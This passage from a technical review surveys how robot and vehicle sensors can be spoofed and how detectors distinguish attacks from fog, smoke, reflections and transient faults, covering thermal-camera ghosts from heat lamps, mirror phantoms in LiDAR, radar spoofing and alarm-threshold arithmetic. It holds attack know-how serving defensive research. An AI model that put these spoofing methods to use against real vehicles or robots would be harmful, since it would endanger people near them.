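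False obstacles from recalibration can appear after their cause has gone. In the stationary tests, the patch took about 25 seconds after recalibration to reach full effect on the T2S and about two minutes on the Boson. In the driving test, the false obstacle stayed in the picture while the car drove 500 metres, which takes 45 seconds at that speed. The frames around a false detection may show no heat source, so the robot should also keep several minutes of earlier thermal data for investigators.

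Some of these figures have caveats. The paper gives an attack-free detection rate (at least 96%) only for a pedestrian crossing in front of a stationary camera at night. It gives none for the approach at 40 kilometres per hour, which began 50 metres away, so some of those pedestrians might have gone undetected even without the lamp. In the daytime tests, the surroundings were 31–33°C, close to a person's temperature, which also makes detection harder. For the night test, the team set the Boson's plateau limit by hand to trigger the linear response.

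Adding a colour camera did not prevent false detections. When the team inserted ghosts into recorded thermal images and left the matching colour images unchanged, two programs that combine both kinds of image still reported a false pedestrian in up to 91% and 98% of cases.

### One symptom, two causes

Bhupathiraju and colleagues name sunlight, tailpipes and motorcycle exhausts as natural triggers. They created the false obstacles with a small heat lamp close to the camera, and they expect larger hot surfaces, such as an engine's exhaust manifold, to have the same effect from farther away, so ordinary traffic could cause false obstacles without an attacker. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026) adds that the distortion arises inside the sensor, so the data are already wrong when the robot receives them.

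| Effect | Trace in the image | Natural cause | Possible sign of a planted source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalisation | Near and far objects darken together while something very hot is in view | Sun, exhaust, flame | Heat where the site has no hot equipment |
| Recalibration | Dark patch that stays on the same pixels as the robot moves | Sun or exhaust during an earlier stop | Patch shaped like a person |
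| Lens reflection | Mirrored copy of a hot object, which moves the opposite way when the camera turns | Flame, exhaust | Hot object shaped like a person |
| Hot smoke or flame | Bright, shifting cloud | Fire | None in the image |
| Equal temperatures | One object fades and the rest stays normal | Warm wall or floor | A heater behind the object |

The traces in the first three rows follow from the experiments, but the last column is inference. In the laboratory, a source had to reach about 60°C to leave a measurable patch, so a patch shaped like a person is suspicious because a bystander's body heat would not leave one. But an attacker can choose a less conspicuous shape, and then the image shows how the patch formed but not whether someone planted the heat. To determine that, the robot needs other evidence, such as a map of the site's heaters and engines or the calculated position of the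 sun.

Some attacks leave none of these traces. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* points out that large heaters, boards of warm bulbs and hot or cold patches worn on the body can give off heat that is physically consistent with a real object. The camera measures this heat correctly, so a check for faulty image processing won't detect the attack.

### Three defences that do not ask who did it

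Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose a defence for each weakness:

1. **Equalisation.** A very hot source shows up as a sharp spike in the count of pixels at each raw value. The defence leaves the spike out when it shares out the grey levels. With a lamp beside a pedestrian, Faster R-CNN then found the pedestrian in 96.3% of frames at 20 metres and in all frames at 10 and 5 metres.
2. **Recalibration.** A counter for each pixel records how many frames in a row the correction has risen. Above a set number, 600 for the Boson, the camera stops updating that pixel until its correction falls again. In the test, this suppressed the patch left by a 30-second exposure.
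3. **Lens reflections.** The defence looks for regions with raw values of about 9,500 or more, which corresponds to roughly 80°C, and darkens the pixels on the opposite side of the centre. It suppressed every ghost in the test.

The paper calls the first two defences "attack aware", but all three respond to heat from any source, so a motorcycle exhaust would trigger them just as a planted lamp does. That is sensible for a defence meant to keep the picture usable, and it may be all a robot needs to carry on safely. None of the three raises an attack alarm, so none has a false-alarm rate. If a builder turned their triggers into alarms, many hot engines would set off false ones. The authors acknowledge that telling real-world artefacts, such as heat reflections, from malicious ones remains difficult.

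Newer work on combining thermal and colour cameras also doesn't identify the cause of a bad thermal frame. *TriNetra* (Bhise, Ahirrao and colleagues, 2026) gives every thermal frame a reliability score between 0 and 1, based on its contrast, sharpness, saturation, alignment and statistical agreement with the colour image. The score averaged about 0.78 on clean frames, 0.69 under severe blur and 0.53 under severe saturation. The detection software gives the thermal image less weight as the score falls. A ghost or dark patch would probably change the score very little, because it covers only a small part of the frame. Smoke might lower the score of a good thermal image, because the smoke-filled colour image no longer agrees with it.

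All three defences also need access to the processing inside the camera. A builder who buys a closed camera cannot add them, but should at least look for a model that outputs raw values and reports each recalibration.

### What the harmless scenes covered

The team checked whether two of the defences damage attack-free images. For equalisation, they compared the new method's output with that of ordinary plateau equalisation on 565 images containing only natural heat, such as sunlight. The mean structural similarity was 0.96, where 1 means identical images. This is reassuring about the picture as a whole, but the measure could miss damage to small objects. A distant person 20 pixels wide and 40 high fills 0.24% of a 640 × 512 image and could fade without changing the average much. Running the detection programs on the 565 images would have been a more direct test.

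The recalibration test used only one pedestrian and one camera. The pedestrian stood 5 metres from the camera for five minutes with the heat source present. Because people sway slightly, the corrections seldom rose for long, and the defence paused its updates for only 3.6 seconds in total. Faster R-CNN still detected the pedestrian with 92% confidence.

The argument that people, at 30–36°C, are too cool to trigger the defence against ghosts doesn't cover a person standing where a ghost would fall. With a flame at (100, 400), as in the earlier example, the defence would darken whatever is at (540, 112), including someone waiting for rescue.

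A burning building would also cause problems for the other two defences. Its walls and ceilings warm steadily for minutes, which the recalibration counter can't distinguish from the effect of a planted lamp. The counter could stop correcting much of the picture while the camera itself is heating up and drifting most. The equalisation defence would have trouble with the flames. For *Understanding Fire Through Thermal Radiation Fields for Mobile Robots*, Wagner, Rao and colleagues (2026) walked a four-legged robot up to a real propane fire with a low-cost thermal camera that measured only up to 192.5°C. Flames are far hotter, so many of their pixels are recorded at the camera's maximum and form a sharp spike. Leaving out that spike may help the camera show a person beside the fire, but treating it as a sign of an attack would cause a false alarm at every fire.

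### Heat scenes for a firefighting robot

An attack detector meant for use in fires needs attack-free recordings of fires, and few suitable ones exist. The International Fire and Safety Journal's *Infrared distortions* describes a technical report that calls for a collection of thermal images made specifically for firefighting in buildings. The research foundation of the NFPA, a US fire-safety body, funded the report. Amon, Hamins and Rowe (2006) provide an early model for such recordings in *First Responder Thermal Imaging Cameras*. They burned liquid and gas fuels, wood, cushions and carpet, and placed thermal imagers at three distances from a heated mannequin in firefighter's clothing.

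The propane experiment adds a wall between the robot and the fire. When a robot rounds such a wall, a very hot object appears in the thermal image within a frame or two, much as if someone had switched on a lamp. But the experiment used a single, controlled fire in the open, and a warehouse fire may have several sources and a layer of hot smoke under the roof.

Simulation can supply some of that variety. In *Fire as a Service*, Wagner, Rao and colleagues (2026) connected a fire simulator to three common robot simulators. Their scenes include a warehouse with fires between the racks, a collision between two vehicles, a kitchen, and a room with smoke collecting under the ceiling. In one test, a simulated robot body took the shortest route past three fires and received up to 8.4 kilowatts of heat per square metre, roughly eight times as much as in full sunlight. That much heat would warm a real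 camera's housing and make its pixels drift. The simulator adds flames and smoke to colour images and calculates the heat reaching the robot, but it does not simulate failing camera streams. To test an attack detector, a builder would have to add a model of the thermal camera, including its equalisation, recalibration and lens reflections.

A useful set of attack-free scenes would include at least these:

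- a person on the opposite side of the picture from a flame, to test the ghost defence
- a room that warms for ten minutes while the robot stands still, to test recalibration
- several fires of different sizes, some beyond the camera's maximum, to test equalisation
- bare metal racks that reflect a fire outside the picture
- a person in protective clothing in front of a warm wall
- a sunlit loading door and a running engine, for the days without a fire.

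The builder can then repeat each scene with a planted heat source and compare the alarms. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* recommends measuring missed genuine hazards as well as resistance to spoofing. In a fire, those hazards include the flames, and a defence that hides a person or a flame has failed even if it never raises a false attack alarm.

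## Comparing sensors with one another and over time

A camera, a thermal camera and a LiDAR on the same robot observe the same scene through the same air, so fog that hides a distant wall from one of them usually affects others too. The physics of scattering predicts roughly how much. Many attacks reach only one sensor, or only the part of its view that faces the attacker. Comparing sensors therefore gives a detector evidence that no single sensor provides, but healthy sensors also often disagree.

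### What the camera predicts for the LiDAR

A LiDAR pulse crosses the fog twice, while light from an object to the camera crosses it once, so the fraction of the pulse's power that survives the fog is the square of the fraction of contrast the camera keeps. If the camera's haze estimate is 0.02 per metre, 13.5% of the LiDAR power should survive the fog for an object 50 metres away, as in the earlier example.

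The wall then disappears from the scan only if the LiDAR had too little power to spare. Suppose it can detect the warehouse's walls and shelves at up to 150 metres in clear air. At 50 metres their echo is nine times as strong as necessary, so the 13.5% left by the fog is still just enough. At 10 metres the echo is 225 times as strong as necessary, and the fog leaves 67% of it. Fog should therefore dim the scan and limit its range to about 52 metres in every direction.

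Suppose the LiDAR receives nothing from a 30-degree sector where the map shows shelves 10 metres away, while the rest of the scan looks as predicted. Fog could cause this only by weakening the shelves' echo more than 225-fold. The camera would then keep less than a fifteenth of the contrast at that distance, so the same 30 degrees of its picture would be almost blank. If the picture shows the shelves clearly, fog is not the cause, but dirt on the LiDAR's window, a hardware fault or an attack could be.

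### Why healthy sensors disagree

The prediction assumes that the air weakens visible light and the LiDAR's near-infrared light equally. This is roughly true of fog, whose droplets are much larger than either wavelength. Fine smoke particles weaken visible light more. If the extinction coefficient is inversely proportional to wavelength, a camera estimate of 0.02 per metre at 0.55 micrometres becomes 0.012 at a LiDAR's 0.905 micrometres, and the factor at 50 metres rises from 13.5% to about 30%. A detector that can't distinguish fog from smoke should accept any factor in this range, which is still far from a total loss of signal.

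Smoke is also patchy. In a fire it collects under the roof, so a LiDAR on a mast may be in smoke while a camera near the floor still has a clear view. Comparing the sensors direction by direction helps with plumes to one side of the robot but not with this difference in height.

Other disagreements have nothing to do with the air:

| Disagreement | Innocent explanation | Attack that could cause it |
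|---|---|---|
| LiDAR detects an object, camera does not | Darkness, glare, a reflection in glass | False LiDAR points, a planted mirror |
| Camera detects an object, LiDAR does not | A poster of a person, a very dark or glossy surface | Erased LiDAR points, a projected image |
| One LiDAR sector is empty, camera image is clear | Dirt on the LiDAR's window, an open loading door | Removal of returns |
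| Camera is washed out, LiDAR is normal | Low sun, headlights | Blinding |
| Thermal camera shows a warm shape, other sensors show nothing | Heat left on a wall by a parked machine | A planted heater |

Most of these entries follow from how the sensors work, not from side-by-side tests. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) warn about the first row in *Seeing is Deceiving*. In the dark, a camera can miss a real obstacle that the LiDAR detects, and a naive check would discard the obstacle as a phantom. They think the main difficulty with such checks is telling whether the sensors disagree because of an attack or for an innocent reason.

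Sensors can also disagree because an object is hidden from one of them, so a checker must know what each sensor can see. *Probabilistic Segmentation for Robust Field of View Estimation* (Hallyburton, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) tests simple ways of estimating this from LiDAR data. One of them, ray tracing, takes the farthest return in each direction as the edge of the visible area. An attacker who adds false points behind a shelf pushes that edge outwards, so the checker wrongly expects the LiDAR to detect objects there. If another robot reports a person behind the shelf, the LiDAR's failure to detect them looks suspicious, although the shelf is blocking its view.

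At most 150 false points were enough to distort the estimate badly. Hallyburton and colleagues replaced ray tracing with a neural network trained on both clean and attacked scans. They ran the network several times with randomly chosen connections switched off and measured how much its answers varied. The answers varied more for attacks missing from the training data, so greater variation is a sign of trouble.

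Finally, an attacker may interfere with several sensors at once. In *Exploiting Physical Dynamics to Detect Actuator and Sensor Attacks in Mobile Robots*, Guo, Kim and colleagues (2017) considered this difficult because each sensor needs its own method of attack and the attacks must be timed to match. They knew of no attack that had corrupted every sensor on a robot. Their argument is weaker for attacks through the air. A smoke machine makes real smoke, which affects the camera and the LiDAR together, in the proportions that physics predicts.

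### Allowing for transient faults

When a wheel slips on a wet patch, the wheel sensors and the LiDAR disagree about the robot's speed for half a second. A detector that treats every transient fault like this as an attack will soon lose its operators' trust. In *Sensor Attack Detection in the Presence of Transient Faults*, Park, Ivanov and colleagues (2015) proposed an algorithm that flags an attack only when the errors exceed what a healthy sensor should produce. The algorithm is more than a decade old and works on single quantities such as speed, not on images, but its logic is easy to inspect.

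Each sensor has a *fault model* made of three numbers. The error bound ε is the largest distance between a correct reading and the true value. The other two, e and w, mean that a healthy sensor exceeds this bound at most e times in any w consecutive readings. The robot doesn't know the true value, so the algorithm compares sensors in pairs:

1. If two readings differ by more than the sum of their error bounds, at least one of them is wrong. The pair is *weakly inconsistent* at that moment.
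2. The algorithm counts a pair's weak inconsistencies over the window, using the shorter window if the two differ. If the count exceeds the sum of the two sensors' permitted errors, at least one sensor has broken its fault model. The pair is now *strongly inconsistent*, and the algorithm raises an attack alarm.
3. To find the culprit, the builder assumes a maximum number of attacked sensors. A sensor that is strongly inconsistent with more sensors than this maximum must itself be under attack.

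Suppose a robot measures its speed with its wheels, its LiDAR and its radar while driving at 1 metre per second. Each sensor may be wrong once in any three readings, so an alarm requires more than two weak inconsistencies between the same two sensors within three readings.

| Reading | Wheels (ε = 0.1) | LiDAR (ε = 0.1) | Radar (ε = 0.2) | Weakly inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.95 | None |
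| 2 | 1.40 | 0.99 | 1.05 | Wheels–LiDAR, wheels–radar |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.50 | 1.02 | Wheels–LiDAR, LiDAR–radar |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.50 | 0.97 | Wheels–LiDAR, LiDAR–radar |
| 5 | 1.01 | 1.50 | 1.00 | Wheels–LiDAR, LiDAR–radar |

At reading 2 the wheels slip, but the algorithm raises no alarm because one error is within the number it allows for them. From reading 3 onwards an attacker makes the LiDAR's speed too high. By reading 4 the wheels and the LiDAR have disagreed three times in a row, so the algorithm raises an alarm but can't yet identify which is at fault. By reading 5 the LiDAR and the radar have also disagreed three times in a row. If at most one sensor is under attack, it must be the LiDAR.

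Manufacturers may supply the three numbers. Otherwise, the builder drives the robot at a known speed, tries many values of ε, and records the largest number of errors in any window for each value. As ε shrinks, this number grows slowly at first, then rises sharply once ordinary noise begins to count as error. The best value of ε is just before that sharp rise.

### How the algorithm did on a ground robot

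Park and colleagues tested it on the LandShark, an electric ground vehicle that measured its speed with a sensor on each side's wheels and with satellite positioning. They built the fault models from four minutes of driving on grass, asphalt and snow. For the test, they recorded 17 attack-free runs of about 50 seconds each, with ten readings a second, and then added simulated attacks on one sensor. The older method in the table uses wider error bounds but raises an alarm at the first reading that doesn't fit with the others. Recall is the share of moments under attack when a method raised an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of attack-free moments when it did.

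| Method | False-alarm rate | Recall, constant error | Recall, random error | Recall, stealthy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.06% | 62.7% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Window of 10 readings | 0.64% | 99.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Window of 50 readings | 0% | 100% | 93.3% | 0% |
| Window of 200 readings | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A rate of 0.64% at ten readings a second means a false attack alarm about every 16 seconds. The longer windows produced no false alarms, but the attack-free runs totaled only about 14 minutes, so even a detector that raises a dozen false alarms an hour could have produced none.

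Longer windows also delay the alarm. With a window of 50, the positioning receiver is allowed 9 errors and the left wheel sensor 11, so an alarm needs at least 21 disagreements, which take 2.1 seconds. With a window of 200, the alarm takes at least 4.7 seconds, and a robot at walking pace may travel 5 metres or more in that time.

The algorithm almost never detected the stealthy attacker, who knew the other sensors' readings and chose false values compatible with them. A follow-up, *Security of Cyber-Physical Systems in the Presence of Transient Sensor Faults* (Park, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017), limits the damage without detecting the attack. It combines the sensors' readings over time into a range that must contain the true speed as long as the attacker's errors look like transient faults. The robot can plan for the worst value in that range.

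### When the fault model is wrong

Park and colleagues prove that their algorithm raises no false alarms, provided every fault model is correct. A model learned on grass, asphalt and snow may not hold on an oily ramp. Smoke is a more serious problem because it can spoil LiDAR data for minutes, far longer than an allowance of a few errors would cover. The builder could raise the allowance, but once two sensors' permitted errors add up to the whole window, no strong inconsistency between them is possible, so the algorithm would tolerate the smoke but miss every attack on that pair.

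It also counts any sensor that breaks its fault model as attacked, whether the cause is a laser or a permanent fault such as a bent bracket. The alarm therefore rules out a transient fault but does not identify the cause. In the formal version of the algorithm, a strong inconsistency stays on record for the rest of the mission, so a builder who uses that version needs a rule for clearing a sensor that has recovered.

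One remedy is to change the fault model with the situation. Jo, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Transient Fault Model for Sensor Attack Detection*, noticed that speed sensors are noisier at higher speeds. They drove a small robot, the Jackal, at five speeds and stored a fault model for each. At 1 metre per second, the error bounds for a wheel sensor and the positioning receiver add up to 0.24. An attack that shifts the receiver's speed reading by 0.22 stays within that sum unless noise pushes the difference above it. At 0.4 metres per second, the bounds add up to 0.15, so the same shift causes a disagreement almost every time.

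In 12 recordings in which the robot slowed from the higher speed to the lower, the fixed version detected the 0.22 shift 13.8% of the time and the adaptive version detected it 100% of the time. For a shift of 0.11, the detection rates were 5.5% and 58.3%. Neither version raised a false alarm. At a speed between two stored ones, the adaptive version uses the model for the higher speed to avoid false alarms, which lowers recall somewhat.

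The same idea could extend to smoke. When a camera or fire panel signals smoke, the LiDAR would switch to a more tolerant model, then return to the strict one when the air clears. Jo and colleagues did not try this, and it would let an attacker who can fake signs of smoke loosen the limits before attacking the LiDAR.

### Checking sensors against the robot's own motion

Comparing sensors by majority vote fails when an attacker corrupts two out of three in the same way. Guo and colleagues therefore also used the robot's commands as evidence. After a command to drive straight ahead, a reported position 7 centimetres to the left is suspicious even if two sensors agree on it.

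Their detector considers several hypotheses in parallel, each treating some sensors as trusted and the rest as suspect. For each hypothesis, it predicts the robot's new position from the old position and the motor commands, corrects the prediction with the trusted sensors, and calculates how well the result fits. It then adopts the best-fitting hypothesis and tests whether the suspect sensors' readings deviate by more than noise would explain. It raises an alarm only after two positive tests in a row, so that a single bump in the floor does not trigger one.

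The test robot was a small, slow Khepera that moved at about 5 centimetres per second in a 3-by-4-metre space. It had wheel sensors, a LiDAR and an indoor positioning system. Across 11 runs with attacks and 9 without, the detector raised a false alarm in 0.86% of the moments without an attack and missed an attack in 0.97% of the moments with one. Most of these errors came just after an attack started or stopped, while the detector was waiting for a second test. When the researchers blocked part of the LiDAR's view, the detector flagged the problem after 0.55 seconds. It also correctly identified two corrupted sensors out of three, but it needed the third to be clean.

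These are good results for a slow robot in a tidy room with a known map, but they don't help tell an attack from an accident. The researchers counted a blocked LiDAR and a cut cable as attacks because they had caused both on purpose. A loose carton in front of the sensor or a worn cable would produce the same readings and the same alarm.

### Checking objects against the scene

Later work applied consistency checks to what the camera sees. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, use corners and edges in the picture as landmarks. Their software works out where each landmark lies in three dimensions, predicts where it should appear in the next picture, and measures how far the prediction misses. The horizontal position of a landmark in the picture is

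u = f · X / Z + c

where X is its distance to the side, Z its distance ahead, f the camera's focal length in pixels and c the centre of the picture. With f = 1,000, a landmark 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead appears 100 pixels right of centre. After the robot drives 2 metres, it should appear at 111 pixels. If false sensor data make the robot believe it has driven 4 metres, the software predicts 125 and misses by 14.

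PhyScout turns this error into different checks for different attacks:

- **False position.** A large error across the whole picture suggests that someone is falsifying the robot's estimate of its own motion. In one simulated attack the error rose to 132, against an alarm threshold of 40.
- **Phantom obstacle.** The landmarks inside the obstacle's box belong to the background, so they don't move as an object at the reported distance should.
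- **Hidden obstacle.** The detection software stops reporting an object, but its landmarks are still where PhyScout predicts them.
- **Wrong label.** The software's label changes from "car" to "bird" while the landmarks carry on as before.

The last two checks depend on the detection software working properly in harmless conditions, and it often doesn't. Feldman and colleagues found that flashing emergency lights can make the software stop detecting a parked car. If the car's landmarks remained visible, PhyScout would register the same pattern as in an attack that hides the car.

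Xu and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0% for their detector, PhyScout, but only from a small indoor test in which a robot approached harmless printed stop signs from three angles. PhyScout also caught every altered sign in that test. It detected simulated attacks within about 75 milliseconds, while the driving software took 208 milliseconds to act on false data, so a warning could arrive before the wrong manoeuvre. To cause false alarms in a recorded street scene, an attacker had to shift more than 62% of the landmarks, which is hard to do with a few stickers.

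PhyScout did not cover heavy fog or very dim light. *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry* (Xu, Deng and Zhang, 2025), which extends PhyScout to robots, included both. It simulated sun, a rainy night, light fog and heavy fog, with ten runs for each attack in each setting. The detector succeeded in 99.5% of cases without fog and in none with fog.

Two rival detectors also fell to 0% in fog. One was PercepGuard (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023, *That Person Moves Like A Car*), which checks whether an object moves as its label suggests it should. It had caught 99% of attacks by people who knew about the defence, while flagging 5% of harmless cases.

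Xu, Deng and Zhang blame the fog failures on the loss of landmarks and on detection boxes that flickered on and off, which led to false detections. Their detector also raised false alarms at motorway speeds, where fewer landmarks stay in view long enough to be useful. They give no overall false-alarm rate. A slow warehouse robot avoids the speed problem, but it could have just as few landmarks in a bare white corridor. On this evidence, a robot should switch such a detector off in fog, or at least ignore its attack alarms, and record that it did so.

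### Exposing mirror phantoms with a thermal camera

A mirror can produce false LiDAR readings without any electronics. The pulse bounces off the mirror, hits a real object, and returns the same way. The LiDAR calculates positions as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so if the mirror is 6 metres away and the object is 4 metres from the mirror, the object appears 10 metres from the LiDAR, behind the mirror. A mirror can also hide an obstacle by deflecting the pulses that would have hit it.

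Yahia and colleagues tried both effects on a car running Autoware, an open-source driving system. At 8 kilometres per hour, the car stopped for the phantom in every successful attack. In some tests it stopped halfway through a turn.

A thermal camera revealed both attacks. It showed only the temperature of the ground where the LiDAR reported a phantom vehicle, and the mirror hiding a traffic cone appeared as a cool rectangle on the warmer road. Comparing LiDAR with thermal images is a promising check because a physical object that reflects laser light will almost always have a temperature of its own.

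The researchers note that contrast disappears when objects and background have similar temperatures, low resolution hides small or distant mirrors, and rain or dirt can cover the lens. They worked only in clear, dry weather and did not build the check into the car's driving system.

The first of these limits is particularly dangerous indoors. A pallet left in place overnight reaches the same temperature as the floor, so it may have no thermal outline. If the robot deletes every LiDAR object without one, it may delete the pallet and drive into it. The check is better suited to detecting phantom people and running vehicles, because real ones should be warm. For other objects, missing heat is a reason for the robot to slow down and look again.

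Confirming that a phantom object is a reflection does little to show whether someone caused it deliberately. Glass doors, polished steel and wet floors, which may be common in a warehouse, produce phantoms by the same geometry as a reflector placed by an attacker. A map of known reflective surfaces would help, because a reflection from a glass door that has been there for years can be explained without an attack.

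### Switching to radar in smoke

Robots built for smoke already compare sensors, but they do so to choose which one to use rather than to detect attacks. *FIRE-LIVWO* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coal-mine robot that combines a LiDAR, a camera, a radar, wheel sensors and motion sensors. The robot uses the haze model to estimate how much light still gets through in each picture. When this estimate drops, it adds the radar's speed measurements and can stop using the camera for positioning.

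A separate check uses the shape of the LiDAR scan. In a long, smooth tunnel, the scan looks the same after the robot moves forward, so it can't be used to work out how far along the tunnel the robot is. The software detects this problem from the mathematics of the scan matching and adds speed measurements from the wheel sensors. In real mines, the average position error was 5.7 metres.

Hu and colleagues designed these checks for smoke and tunnels, so we can only infer how they would behave under attack. A lamp that spreads veiling light over the picture would lower the contrast, and the robot would probably treat this as smoke. Relying more on radar would be sensible whether the cause was smoke or the lamp, but nobody would learn of the attack. A false wall in the LiDAR data is more dangerous. The shape check tests whether the scan contains enough structure to fix a position, and a well-placed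 false wall adds structure, so the attack might make the robot rely more on the LiDAR.

The monitor on Mukherjee and colleagues' tunnel robot has a different weakness. If an attacker spoofs the radar, the gap between the LiDAR and radar positions grows, and the monitor may mark the healthy LiDAR as degraded. The robot would then navigate by the spoofed radar.

When two sensors disagree, comparing them doesn't show which one is wrong. The robot should therefore check a third source, such as measurements from its wheels, before it switches to the radar. It should also keep checking the radar afterwards, because an attacker can predict which sensor to target if the robot always falls back on the same one.

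### Combining the cues

A detector has to combine several pieces of evidence because no single comparison identifies the cause. It usually weighs each cue by its *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as often the cue appears with one cause as with another. If the cues are independent, the detector can multiply their ratios.

The table uses invented numbers to compare fog with the other possible causes of the empty 30-degree sector in the earlier LiDAR example. The first row assumes that a loss stays within one sector in 5% of fog incidents, 20% of faults and 50% of attacks.

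| Cue | Fog | Fault | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR returns vanish in one sector only | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Camera image is clear in that direction | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| Empty sector keeps its compass direction when the robot turns | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Product | 1 | 1.6 | 80 |

The third cue, whether the disturbance turns with the robot, separates faults from attacks. A broken part or a dirty window usually turns with it, while an attacker's device or a patch of smoke stays where it is. Together, the cues are 80 times as likely under an attack as under fog, and 50 times as likely under an attack as under a fault. The odds that an attack is under way are lower than these ratios because fog and faults are far more common than attacks to begin with.

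Multiplying the factors gives the wrong result when two cues share a cause. Suppose the builder runs a second haze program on the same picture, and it also finds the air clear. Counting this as another factor of 8 raises the product from 80 to 640. But if the second program always gives the same result as the first, it adds no information, and the correct product is still 80.

Overlap between different sensors is harder to notice. A smoke layer at the height of the LiDAR but above the camera's view can produce the first two cues together. Suppose the second cue appears in 10% of fog incidents and the third in 80%. If the cues were independent, all three would occur together in 5% × 10% × 80% of fog incidents, or 4 in 1,000. If they instead occur together in 20 of every 1,000 recorded fog incidents, the ratio for attack against fog falls from 80 to 16.

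Repeated readings from one sensor are not fully independent either. Guo and colleagues set each sensor test to give a false positive 0.5% of the time. If false positives were independent, two in a row would occur in 0.0025% of moments. In one run with no sensor attack, the detector raised false sensor alarms in 1% of moments, 400 times as often. The researchers were interfering with the wheels in that run, which may explain part of the excess, but errors that persist from one reading to the next would also increase false alarms.

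The safest approach is to count how often the whole combination of cues occurs in recordings of fog, faults and staged attacks. Few builders have enough recordings for that. The others can group cues that share a sensor or a likely cause and use only the strongest cue from each group. This may understate the evidence for an attack, but it keeps one misleading smoke layer from being counted several times.

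## Setting the alarm threshold when attacks are rare

Once a detector combines its cues into a score, someone has to choose the score at which it raises an attack alarm. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Precision also depends on the base rate of attacks, which the builder can't choose and usually doesn't know.

### From base rate to precision

Suppose a detector judges N moments and a share π of them contain an attack. With recall R, it raises an alarm in πRN of the attacked moments. The other (1 − π)N moments produce (1 − π)FN false attack alarms, where F is the false-alarm rate per attack-free moment. Dividing the real alarms by all alarms gives the precision, and N cancels out:

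precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

In this invented example, a robot checks its sensor data for attacks in ten-second windows. In 1,000 hours it checks 360,000 windows, and 10 of them contain an attack, so the base rate is 1 in 36,000. Its detector, which is better than most in the earlier sections, has a recall of 95%. Fog fills 5% of the windows.

| Weather | Windows | False-alarm rate per attack-free window | False alarms |
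|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 18,000 | 2% | 360 |
| Clear air | 342,000 | 0.01% | 34 |
| Both | 360,000 | 0.11% | 394 |

On average the detector also raises 9.5 real alarms, so its precision is 9.5 out of 404, or 2.4%. A guard who checks every alarm will find more than 40 false ones for each real one, even though the detector has a recall of 95% and a false-alarm rate of only 0.11%.

Perfect recall would raise precision only to 2.5%. Cutting the false-alarm rate in fog to the clear-air rate would leave 36 false alarms in total and raise precision to about 21%.

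The average also combines very different rates for clear air and fog. If attacks are equally common in all weather, 21% of alarms in clear air are real, but only 0.13% of alarms in fog are, or about one in 760.

Precision also depends on whether alarms or incidents are counted. Suppose the 360 fog alarms fall on 12 mornings, and the guard treats each morning as one incident. There are then 46 false incidents instead of 394 false alarms, and precision rises to 17%. The guard has much less work, but a real attack on one of those mornings would probably go unnoticed among the false alarms.

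### Axelsson's argument

The *base-rate fallacy* is the mistake of ignoring how rare something is when interpreting a positive test. If a disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and a test is right 99% of the time for both the sick and the healthy, a person who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies the same arithmetic to software that looks for intruders in computer systems.

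In the journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson imagined a small office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, precision is only 66% even with perfect recall, and 58% with 70% recall. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is at most about 2%.

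Axelsson thought operators would soon learn to ignore alarms if half of them were false. No experiments on security staff existed, so this judgement relied on studies of people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships. Axelsson also assumed the base rate of attacks. Several of the detectors Axelsson compared had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for the imagined network. The calculation applies to any detector of rare events, although those products no longer exist.

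The robot's base rate is close to that of Axelsson's network. For half of its attack alarms to be real, it could raise no more than about 9.5 false ones in 1,000 hours, a false-alarm rate of 0.0026% per window. The absence of an alarm is also less informative than it seems, because 99.997% of all windows contain no attack. A seller could truthfully claim a figure of 99.9999% for windows without an alarm, but that figure is high mainly because attacks are rare.

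### How a test can make precision look high

*Lost in Fog* reports a precision of at least 0.79 in every condition it tested, including one with a false-alarm rate of 27.1%. The driving software it tested plans a path for the next 6.4 seconds and writes a short explanation of the plan. The researchers ran the software on 1,996 driving scenes, first with clean camera images and then with eight kinds of disturbance, including fog, darkness, excess brightness and noise. If a disturbance changed even one word of the explanation, that counted as an alarm.

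The alarm was meant to signal unsafe driving, not an attack. An event counted as unsafe if the disturbance moved the planned path by more than 5 metres, a figure that combines the gaps at all 64 points of the path. A shift of about 0.6 metres at every point is enough to exceed it, which helps explain why unsafe events were so common. All the disturbances imitated natural degradation, so every alarm in the test would be false if a builder used this signal to detect attacks.

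The table's last column gives precision recalculated for a base rate of 1 unsafe event in 10,000, with recall and the false-alarm rate unchanged.

| Disturbance | Unsafe events in the test | Recall | False-alarm rate per safe scene | Precision in the test | Precision at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light fog | 18.1% | 76.5% | 3.7% | 0.82 | 0.2% |
| Heavy fog | 47.3% | 60.0% | 10.2% | 0.84 | 0.06% |
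| Excess brightness | 34.7% | 72.8% | 10.2% | 0.79 | 0.07% |
| Heaviest noise | 70.6% | 63.3% | 27.1% | 0.85 | 0.02% |

With the heaviest noise, 70.6% of the scenes were unsafe, so only the other 29.4% could produce a false alarm. This is how precision could be highest even though the false-alarm rate was also highest. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, only one alarm in about 4,300 would be real.

The paper concludes that the alarm is reliable when it goes off. That conclusion is fair for a car whose camera is already known to be failing badly, because most of the planned paths were unsafe in that condition. The same conclusion would be wrong for a year of ordinary driving. The paper doesn't claim that a car could use this monitor, since the alarm needs a clean copy of each disturbed image. The software also took 8 to 15 seconds per scene.

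### When an alarm is worth raising

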